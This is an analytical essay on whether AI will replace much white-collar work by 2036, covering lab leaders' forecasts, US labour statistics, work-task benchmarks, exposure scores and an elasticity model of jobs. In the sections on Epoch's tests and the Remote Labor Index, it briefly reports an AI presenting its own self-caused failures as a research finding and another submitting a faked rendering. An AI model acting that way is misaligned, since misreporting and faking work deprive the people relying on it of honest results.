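# AI and white-collar job loss over the next ten years: displacement, backlash and preparation

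## The argument and its terms

Knowledge work, or white-collar work, is paid work that consists mainly of handling information, such as analysis, writing, coding, administration, law and accounting. Many people expect AI to take over much of it within about ten years, and some expect the people this harms to turn against the technology, its makers or the political order. The idea reached a wide public in May 2025, when the news site Axios interviewed Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Amodei said AI could remove half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. He also described a scenario he thought quite possible, in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, and a fifth of people don't have jobs.

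For scale, US unemployment reached 10 per cent in October 2009, after the financial crisis. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, a rise from 4 to 10 per cent would mean about ten million more people out of work. Amodei's prediction has not come true so far, but it runs until May 2030.

### What the laboratory heads have said since

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*). He sounded milder in May, when he told a New York audience that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone does the remaining 10 per cent, which grows to fill the working day and makes each person about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI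 white-collar bloodbath*, traces this idea to the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines raised the use of coal because cheaper power found more uses. Amodei quickly added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, and that an economy under that much strain may not adjust in the usual way.

By June Amodei was repeating the warning. *Policy on the AI Exponential* described a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and Amodei suspected that the technology itself might be the cause, because it replicates human thinking so broadly. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, listed serious economic disruption among AI's risks and called for slower progress. The same month Anthropic published scenarios for the US job market at three levels of disruption, from which Jassem (2026)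 took the headline figure in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*. That figure is a share of all white-collar jobs, whereas "half" referred only to entry-level ones. If entry-level posts made up a quarter of white-collar work (a number chosen only for the arithmetic), losing half of them would eliminate one white-collar job in eight, a smaller loss than one in five.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, became less alarmed about job losses from AI and then somewhat more alarmed again. He had spent much of a year describing customer-service jobs as "totally, totally gone" in the near future, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*. In May 2026 he told a bank's conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", as Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely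 to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) reports. Part of his explanation was that he had let an AI answer his messages, found that people care whether a person is replying, and gone back to answering some of them himself. He added that the risk might still materialise. In October he told an audience at Stanford's business school that AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, though more slowly than many expect, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z* (Fore, 2026). The May and October remarks are compatible, because many jobs can disappear in their present form without total employment collapsing if new ones appear fast enough. Fortune quotes Altman as expecting "new kinds of jobs".

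The shortest timetable came from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks, and Fortune (2026) presented this as an 18-month deadline for law and business graduates. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him at greater length. Speaking of the work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers, he said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months. His prediction, which runs to August 2027, is about tasks and leaves open how many lawyers a firm will employ afterwards. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, disagrees with the company's chief executive about the near term. He wrote in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment and that he did not expect one within a year, though he noted softer hiring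 of young workers in exposed jobs.

Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), a Chinese article on the reversals of Altman and Amodei, offers several reasons for the change in tone in the spring: planned share listings, public hostility, job figures that showed no mass losses, and AI that cost more and performed worse than its makers had promised. Lichtenberg leaves it open whether Amodei had learned something or had found the old message too politically damaging. Motive does not settle much here, since a forecast that software will replace staff also advertises the software. Altman's own assessment is more useful: he told the Sydney conference that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic consequences. These are separate claims, so a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other, and the popular prediction combines several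 of them.

### Five premises

Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. Capability. Within about ten years, AI will be able to do most knowledge work.
2. Job loss. Firms will then need far fewer people to do it.
3. Backlash. The people affected will turn against AI, its makers or the governments that permit it.
4. Fear. The expectation of loss can produce the same reaction before the losses come, or without them.
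5. Prevention. Income support and planning can prevent that reaction.

The full sequence from capability to job loss to backlash is less likely than it seems, because each step depends on the one before. Someone who gives a 70 per cent chance to the capability arriving, 70 per cent to job loss if it does, and 70 per cent to backlash if the jobs go has committed to only a 34 per cent chance of the whole sequence. Fear alone could also cause a backlash. If it did so in three out of ten of the remaining cases, the total chance of a backlash would rise to 54 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The fear premise also creates a problem for the prevention premise, because a payment that replaces lost income has no obvious benefit for a person who has not lost any.

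Splitting the argument also helps to explain why informed people disagree so much. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, says that forecasts of AI's effect on work diverge because they depend on several things that are hard to predict, including how fast the technology improves, how quickly firms adopt it, how far it can substitute for people, and how well firms and workers adapt. Forecasters who agree about AI's performance on every benchmark can therefore still differ by millions of jobs in their estimates.

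### One office, three outcomes

Suppose an insurer's claims office employs 100 people, and AI could do or speed up 40 per cent of their tasks. That 40 per cent is the office's exposure. Researchers usually estimate exposure for whole occupations, from lists of tasks. Exposure describes the work and doesn't by itself show how many jobs will be lost. At least three things could happen next.

The insurer could lay off 20 of its 100 employees. It could instead freeze hiring. If ten people a year retire or leave for other jobs and nobody replaces them, 80 remain after two years, a reduction called attrition. Or it could keep all 100 and change their duties, so that software drafts the routine letters while the staff spend their time on disputed claims. Displacement means the loss of jobs, or of openings that would have existed, because AI does the work. The layoff and the freeze each displace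 20 jobs, and the change of duties displaces none.

Official US statistics count the three cases differently. The government counts a person as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. People waiting to be recalled from a temporary layoff also count. The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of the labour force, which is everyone who has a job or counts as unemployed. The participation rate is the labour force as a share of the adult population.

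| Statistic | Layoff of 20 | Freeze, from 100 to 80 | New duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payroll jobs (monthly survey of employers) | Down 20 at once | Down 20 over two years | No change |
| Layoffs (turnover survey) | Up 20 | No change | No change |
| Hires (turnover survey) | No change | Down | No change |
| Unemployment rate | Up while the 20 search | Up only if would-be recruits search longer | No change |
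| Participation rate | Down if some stop looking | Down if leavers retire or would-be recruits never start looking | No change |
| Pay, hours, output per worker | Output per worker may rise | Output per worker may rise | The only place a change could show |

A hiring freeze harms the 20 people the insurer would otherwise have hired, but nobody can identify them, and they don't know who they are either. Some find other work, some stay at university, and some look for longer. A freeze is also the case to expect first. In the sequence Axios described in 2025, employers stop creating new posts, then stop refilling old ones, and only then replace the people they have. Axios's own managers already had to explain why AI would not be doing a job before they could get approval to fill it. If that sequence is right, the unemployment rate will be one of the last figures to change.

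The unemployment rate can even fall when nobody has found a job. In a town with 1,000 people in the labour force and 42 of them unemployed, the rate is 4.2 per cent. If two of the 42 give up looking, the town has 40 unemployed in a labour force of 998, and the rate falls to 4.0 per cent. For reasons like this, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals for the US government published alongside Amodei's June essay, tells governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income as well as unemployment. The statistics in the table also don't identify causes. Twenty layoffs at the insurer are counted the same way whether it bought software or lost customers, so measuring displacement requires estimating how many jobs there would have been without AI.

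The US figures for November 2026 show why the choice of statistic matters. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent even though employers cut 6,000 jobs in a month when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by one million over the year. Hourly wages rose by 3 per cent over twelve months, while prices rose by 3.7 per cent. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", on the grounds that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described a country with little hiring and little firing. Widespread attrition would produce the same pattern. But the jobs lost in November were in government, leisure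 and hospitality, transport and retail, none of which is mainly associated with knowledge work, and retirement or lower immigration can also shrink a labour force. The figures rule out mass unemployment as of late 2026, but some workers may still have been displaced.

### What counts as backlash, and as preventing it

Reactions against AI come in three grades: hostile opinion, political action and violence. Polls measure hostile opinion, but it does not count as backlash, which means organised action. A person can dislike AI for years, use it daily and never vote on it. Political action covers votes, laws, strikes, lawful protest and union bargaining. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) describes a good deal of it by June 2026. The largest US union federation was demanding guarantees against layoffs and pay cuts from AI, and residents near Philadelphia had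 put up signs against data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers. Law enforcement agencies in Philadelphia had also warned that extremist groups could target data centres, but the warning does not show that any violence had occurred.

Opposition to AI is evidence for the backlash premise only where job loss, or the fear of it, is driving the opposition. Amodei regards hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. He may be right, but neighbours also complain of noise, strained water supplies and higher electricity bills, and people would object to those even if no office jobs were at risk.

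"Prevent" means something different at each grade. Preventing hostile opinion would mean either persuading people or removing what they object to. Amodei rejects persuasion, arguing that people worry about AI because the risks are real, not because the industry markets it badly. Prevention may not be the right aim for political action, since a union that wins a no-layoff clause, or a majority that votes for a tax on AI companies, is using democratic means for their ordinary purpose. A government might reasonably hope to prevent the underlying grievance, or a law written in panic that harms the people it should help. Violence is the only grade where "prevent" has its plain meaning and almost nobody disputes the goal. A programme that prevented it could therefore succeed in the sense that matters most, even if AI remained unpopular and an election issue.

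### Why ten years is a hard horizon

Ten years is a long time in AI. Amodei points out that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, and he thinks another year or two of the same trend would probably bring what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Suleyman's predicted deadline passes by 2027 and Amodei's by 2030. Little job loss in the 2026 figures is weak evidence about 2036, because the systems that would displace workers may not exist yet.

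The same ten years are short for people and institutions. An American who starts college in autumn 2026 and wants to be a lawyer must choose the profession on the evidence of 2026 but won't enter it until 2033, after four years of college and three of law school. A child who starts school at six this year will be 16 in ten years. A 45-year-old accountant will be 55, still seven years too young to claim a Social Security pension, and few employers are keen to train a beginner of that age. Amodei estimates that Congress can take several years to act. After that, an agency has to write rules, hire staff and build a system to pay people.

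If retraining schemes, school curricula and benefit systems are to work in the early 2030s, governments therefore need to decide on them in the late 2020s, probably before employment data can show who needs them. Waiting for proof is risky, but so is acting on a forecast that the forecasters revised twice in one year. Anthropic concedes that AI may advance so quickly that some of the company's proposals become inadequate before any government can carry them out.

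## Whether AI could do most knowledge work by 2036

The first premise is that by about 2036, AI will be able to do most knowledge work well enough for employers to use the results. Support for this comes mostly from steep trends. The main evidence against it is that AI still fails most tests in which it attempts the work of real jobs.

### Longer tasks

One common measure of progress is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long a task can be before an AI's success rate drops below a chosen level. A three-hour horizon at 80 per cent means the AI succeeds about four times in five on tasks that take a person three hours. The AI itself may finish much sooner. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI, reports that most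 forecasters expected the 80 per cent horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but that it got there in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which still looked on track in October.

Going from three hours to six between April and December would be a doubling in eight months. At that pace, the horizon would reach a 40-hour working week in late 2028 and a 2,000-hour working year in 2032. At half that pace, it would reach them in 2030 and 2038. These dates are extrapolated from two points, one of them a prediction, and nobody can check them by timing people on many year-long tasks. But the trend could slow a good deal and still bring week-long assignments within reach well before 2036.

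AI is also getting quicker at operating ordinary software. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 simulated minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

Games are another way to test long chains of decisions. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model won 20 per cent, against an estimated 85 per cent for top players. Professional work includes many easy and many hard tasks, and models can quickly succeed at the easy version of a task while remaining far behind experts on the hard one.

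### What AI costs beside a salary

AI companies usually charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, costs $8 per million tokens it takes in and $40 per million it produces, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Suppose a task takes an employee a full day and costs the firm $480 in wages and overheads, or $60 an hour. An AI agent that takes in five million tokens and produces half a million would cost $60, an eighth as much. But someone has to check the result, which might take two hours and cost another $120. If the work is unusable, the employee has to do the task from scratch. If p is the share of usable attempts, the expected cost of trying AI first is 60 + 120 + 480 × (1 − p) dollars.

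| Usable attempts | Expected cost per task | Compared with the employee alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | $583 | $103 more |
| 50% | $420 | $60 less |
| 90% | $228 | $252 less |

The break-even point is 37.5 per cent. All these inputs are invented, and the example pessimistically assumes that people redo failed work from scratch, when they can often repair a flawed draft. Still, the example shows why a low price per token doesn't make AI cheap to use. Halving the token price saves $30 per task, whereas raising the success rate from 50 to 90 per cent saves $192.

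Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. The newest models are still too expensive for simple work, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. A firm that wants routine letters drafted will buy a cheaper model, and the range of routine work that cheaper models can do grows each year.

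### Copying, and why computer work comes first

Once a developer has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as its chips and electricity allow. Within months of the first AI system able to do a job, there could therefore be enough copies for a whole profession, whereas training that many people would take years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, about twelve times the US labour force, which Stewart describes as an upper bound. However, the estimate assumes that the agents run on cheap models, which are the least suited to difficult work. Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, such as misreading a tax rule, whereas human accountants make different mistakes and catch some of each other's.

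AI can take on work done wholly on a computer sooner than manual work because the materials and results are already files. An agent needs a login and permission to use it. To replace a plumber or a care worker, somebody would have to build, sell and maintain a robot for each place where the work happens.

But many white-collar jobs are only partly computer work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who teaches at the Wharton business school, calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence. He defines this as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He adds that this definition excludes most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. A lawyer, for example, also appears in court and calms clients. The argument about computers therefore applies better to tasks than to whole occupations.

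### Tests on the work of real jobs

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI agents to do his job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he proposed picking tasks that people do regularly, testing how well AI does them, and repeating the test as AI improves. The agents failed every task, but Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

Epoch then widened the test in October, giving six models 11 tasks from its own work in graphic design, research project design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on data centres. Mantell and Stewart report that each model got about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help. Epoch graded the output against the list of requirements it would apply to its own staff.

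Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They warn that this does not mean the models are 65 per cent of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements first. A manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of AI work in the test. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under study. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean one.

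Newer models did no better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that Epoch again graded work by hand against what it expects of employees, this time from six models, and none met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, the standardised tests on which developers compare models. That 17-point gap is good evidence that benchmarks miss much of what an employer needs.

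Hong also found that the models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for firms that hope to use AI to check AI output. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

"None on any task" is less damning than it sounds. The pass mark is the standard of a specialised research institute, which some paid human work would also fail to meet. The models tested in October also got no comments on a first draft, which a new employee would get. Before that test, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time, and staff now partly automate that step. If a tester keeps removing the tasks that AI has mastered, only tasks that AI still fails will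 remain in the test.

Among tests of paid work, AI has improved fastest on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. Human judges compare the AI's result with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's is at least as good. The best agent's rate was 2.5 per cent when the index came out. Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

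That rise took eight months, and some of it may have come from better tools around the models. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours of computing time per project, and a second agent that criticised the first one's work as a demanding client would. An employer could set up a similar system. The Decoder also reports that GPT-5.5 submitted a faked rendering, which a judge could detect only by inspecting the 3D model's geometry. Such checks take expertise and time, so the two hours in the cost example could easily be too few.

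Tests of other professional work show a similar shortfall, though each was built to be hard. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a test on which the best model scored 12 per cent when the test launched in November. The designers drew its 206 tasks from fields where they think the strongest AI is worth most, such as chip design, law, finance and biology, and deliberately left out insurance, property and government. A low score on this test is therefore little evidence of how AI would perform in an insurer's claims office.

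*DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work by Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, is closer to everyday practice. In one case, a client who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The agent correctly concluded that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027, which a good accountant would have told her even though she hadn't asked.

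### Exposure scores

Most of the widely quoted figures on which jobs AI could affect come from a different method, which relies on judgments about tasks rather than tests of AI doing them. The best-known scores are from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the team built them from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the activities in each occupation. For each activity, human raters and a language model judged whether an AI tool would cut the time needed by at least half without lowering quality. An occupation's exposure is the share of its activities that meet this test. On this measure, 80 per cent of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent have at least half.

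A task counts as exposed if AI can speed it up, so an exposure of 50 per cent doesn't mean that AI could do half the job alone. The scores also depend heavily on the rater. Lund and colleagues describe a replication in which three newer models were the raters, and their average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The scores differed most for supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work.

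One problem with a list of tasks is that it leaves out how the tasks connect. If a job consists of ten steps in a row and an AI gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it completes all ten without an error only 11 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. This is a simplification, because real agents can notice and correct some mistakes. Still, AI can score well on every item in a job description and be useless for the job. A modest gain on each step can also take it from useless to dependable fairly suddenly, after years of failing tests on whole jobs.

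Responsibility is missing from the list too. Somebody has to sign the accounts and answer to the client or the court if they are wrong. A better model doesn't remove that need, though a change in the law or in what insurers will cover might. The list also leaves out knowledge nobody has written down, such as which client wants bad news by telephone, or what an editor means by "short". Lund and colleagues say task ratings omit tacit knowledge, relationships and workflow, among other things. Access to a firm's old files and messages would give an agent some of this knowledge, but Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's charts and still missed the point of them.

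The 2023 scores may also understate what AI can do now, since the raters had GPT-4 in mind. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch's benchmark index, and the leading models had reached 169 by October 2026. The scores are also incomplete in ways that overstate what AI can do, and nobody knows how far the two errors offset each other.

### The record of forecasts

Todd compared 18 months of predictions about AI with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

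The biggest surprise came in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions with a million-dollar reward each. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve an open problem of that scale, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked solution to one of the seven. Todd had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

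Forecast errors have been smaller for measures closer to ordinary work. Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. Most forecasters expected 4 per cent of work tasks to be done with AI's help by the end of 2025, and the outcome was 5.7 per cent. Todd and most others expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd's forecast that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

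Other comparisons of forecasts with results qualify Todd's headline slightly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts from a survey with the actual results. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40 per cent, against an actual 40.7) and too low on an earlier version of OSWorld (60 per cent, against 72.6). The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Some groups of forecasters have therefore done well, but the clear errors were again underestimates. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, also found that entrants in a forecasting tournament with prize money had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

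This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses the first premise as hype, but it gives much less support to the idea that forecasts about jobs are also too slow. Developers can train a model on millions of attempts at any task a computer can mark, which includes most benchmark questions but not advising a nervous client or choosing a research project that will look worthwhile in three years. Eighteen months is also a short record for a ten-year forecast. Todd attributes many of the errors to doubt in early 2025 over whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. It did, but the claim that has held up so far is that the main sources of progress would keep working through 2028, eight years short of 2036.

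By 2036, AI will more likely than not be able to do most knowledge work that is done on a computer, can be specified in advance and can be checked by someone else. The systems that fail at this work today are improving within months, and 2036 is ten years away. Most knowledge work also includes dealing with people, handling unstated requirements and taking the blame, and the evidence doesn't support a confident forecast either way for whole jobs of that kind. Epoch's tests began only in 2026, so forecasters have almost no track record on such work.

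## Whether automated tasks would become lost jobs

Even if AI can do most knowledge work by 2036, firms won't necessarily need far fewer people. Customers usually buy more of a service when it gets cheaper, and new kinds of work may appear. Whether automated tasks become lost jobs therefore depends largely on how much more customers would buy and how quickly automation happens.

### Three effects of automation

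Many economists approach the question through a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed. An early version, *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), showed that automation can reduce employment and even wages, while new tasks for people have the opposite effect. Their later *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats production as a list of tasks that either people or capital (machines and software) can do. Making shirts, for example, takes design, weaving, accounting and marketing.

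Automating a task affects workers in two opposite ways. People no longer do the task, so a smaller share of the industry's income goes to wages (the displacement effect). But production also gets cheaper, so output grows and firms want more people for the tasks that remain (the productivity effect).

Suppose an industry adds $100 million of value a year and pays out 60 per cent of it, or $60 million, in wages. If automation cuts labour's share to 50 per cent, the industry has to grow to $120 million to keep total pay the same. If it grows only to $110 million, total pay falls to $55 million, even though the industry is more productive than before. That fall could come from fewer jobs or lower wages.

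Mediocre automation can harm workers more than brilliant automation, because it is just good enough to replace people but saves too little to make the industry grow. Acemoglu and Restrepo call it "so-so technology". Their example is automated customer service, and in 2019 they suspected that some uses of AI would also be so-so.

The third effect is reinstatement, the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread, labour's share of income in American farming fell from 33 to 17 per cent. Demand for labour still rose across the economy because activity shifted to industry, where labour's share rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890. Some of the new jobs were clerical, so office work partly grew out of an earlier wave of automation.

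But new tasks don't always keep up with automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement reduced US demand for labour by 0.48 per cent a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new tasks added back 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70 per cent a year, while the gain from new tasks fell to 0.35 per cent. They infer both effects from changes in each industry's wage share, assuming that no industry both automates and creates new tasks in the same five years. The figures are therefore rough, but they still make it hard to assume that new tasks will always offset displacement.

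An AI system that can do most computer work might also be able to do most new computer work as soon as that work appears. In the illustrative model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income settles at about 60 per cent if new tasks for people offset automation, and at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear.

### A formula for jobs in one service

A short formula shows how displacement and productivity combine in a single service, such as tax advice. Let one unit of the service cost 1 when people do all the work. AI then takes over a share a of the work, at a fraction c of what people cost. The human part of each unit now costs 1 − a and the AI part costs c × a. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of a unit, the price is

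p = (1 − a) + ca

The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If e stays constant, sales are p^(−e) times their old level. Each unit needs only 1 − a as much human work as before, so employment, which starts at 1, becomes

L = (1 − a) × p^(−e)

If AI costs a tenth as much as people (c = 0.1) and e is 1.5, then when AI does half the work, the price is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 and sales are 2.45 times as high as before AI. People do the other half of the work, and half of 2.45 is about 1.23, so the service employs 23 per cent more people than it did before AI.

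| Share of work done by AI | Price | Jobs if e = 1.5 | Jobs if e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.23 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 0.145 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| 99% | 0.109 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

With the higher elasticity, jobs can grow for years and then collapse. They peak at 35 per cent above the starting level when AI does 78 per cent of the work, and return to the starting level at 94 per cent. If AI took over another tenth of the work each year, the service would add staff for almost eight years. After nine years it would still employ more people than at the start, and after ten it would employ nobody. Someone who saw the employment figures in year eight would reasonably conclude that AI creates jobs in this service.

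Jobs collapse because the price can't fall below the cost of the AI. Raising automation from 90 to 99 per cent removes nine tenths of the remaining human work in each unit but cuts the price by only 43 per cent, so sales don't rise enough to make up for the lost work. With the lower elasticity, jobs shrink from the start.

The formula also shows that so-so technology, which replaces workers but saves little money, is worse for jobs than technology that saves a lot. Jobs grow at first only if e is greater than 1/(1 − c), which is 1.11 for an AI that costs a tenth as much as people. For an AI that costs 80 per cent as much, e would have to exceed 5. If the more expensive AI did half the work in a service with an elasticity of 1.5, jobs would fall by 41 per cent, whereas they would rise by 23 per cent with the cheaper one.

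These results rest on the strong assumptions that wages stay fixed, no new tasks appear, and firms pass all their savings on to customers. If a firm has little competition and keeps the savings as profit, sales don't grow and employment is 1 − a. If this were a forecast, I'd consider constant elasticity the weakest assumption.

A constant elasticity of 1.5 means that customers of a service that is 90 per cent automated buy twelve times as much of it as before. That is unlikely for tax preparation, since few people need more than one return a year. Cheaper claims processing doesn't lead an insurer's customers to have more accidents, so the elasticity for a claims office is probably well below 1, and an office of 100 people would shrink to about 67 when AI does half the work. Demand for legal advice may respond more to lower prices, since many people who could use a lawyer can't afford one.

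History suggests that elasticities start high and fall as people's needs are met. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, estimated them for three American industries:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the mills hired more workers. Later, Americans had enough cloth, and production jobs in cotton and synthetic weaving fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports. Jobs in a service can therefore collapse well before AI does 94 per cent of the work, if customers have no use for more of that service.

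Bessen was fairly optimistic about the ten or twenty years after 2019, because automation had nearly always been partial. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only elevator operator had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Software that searches legal documents had even coincided with more jobs for paralegals. But Bessen's argument applies only while people still do part of the work, because once a machine does all of it, higher demand for the service doesn't create jobs.

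### The amount of work isn't fixed

Economists often object that predictions of mass unemployment assume a fixed amount of work, so that every task AI does leaves one fewer for people. They call this assumption the lump-of-labour fallacy. When tax advice gets cheaper, for example, clients either buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, such as restaurant meals, which require cooks.

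A simulation suggests how much the fallacy can distort a forecast. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, modelled a labour market with 300 people and 25 firms, then let AI systems apply for the same jobs at 70 per cent of the human wage. Unemployment rose by 23.7 percentage points when the number of positions was fixed, but by 4.1 points when firms could create positions. The increase also varied with the elasticity of demand, from 7.2 points at an elasticity of 1.5 to close to zero at 8.

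Taking the objection into account therefore eliminates most, but not all, of the job losses in this model. Unemployment rose most, by 9.2 points, when AI cost exactly as much as people. Firms dismissed nobody in that case, but they expanded less and filled many of their openings with AI. Fofanah stresses that the parameters are stylised, and wages in the model can't adjust. The simulation also assumes the same kind of demand curve as the formula above, so the agreement between the two isn't independent evidence.

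The objection also leaves open who does the new work. Clients who save money on tax advice create work for cooks if they spend the savings on restaurant meals, but very little work for anyone if they spend them on another AI service.

### Work that only people can do

Another objection is that people will keep the steps AI can't do, and that these bottlenecks will become more valuable as the other steps get cheaper. Amodei's remark in May 2026 about the remaining 10 per cent of a job relies on this idea. The formula supports him if demand is elastic, since the service then has 21 per cent more jobs at 90 per cent automation than it had at the start.

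However, at that point the human tenth of the work accounts for more than half the cost of the service (0.10 out of 0.19), which gives AI developers and their customers a strong reason to automate it next. Whether people keep that work depends on why AI can't do it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that physical tasks may need so much computing power that people keep doing them for a long time, or even indefinitely, but that would protect plumbers more than accountants.

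The law can create bottlenecks too. A rule that an accountant must sign every set of accounts means a firm still needs accountants, but it protects few jobs, because one accountant can sign the work of ten colleagues or of a thousand AI agents. A duty to check the work properly protects more. If checking takes two hours of what used to be an eight-hour task, AI can do at most 75 per cent of the work. With AI at a tenth of the human cost, the formula then gives 35 per cent more jobs than at the start if e is 1.5. If demand responds weakly to price, with e at 0.5, it gives 56 per cent fewer jobs despite the duty to check.

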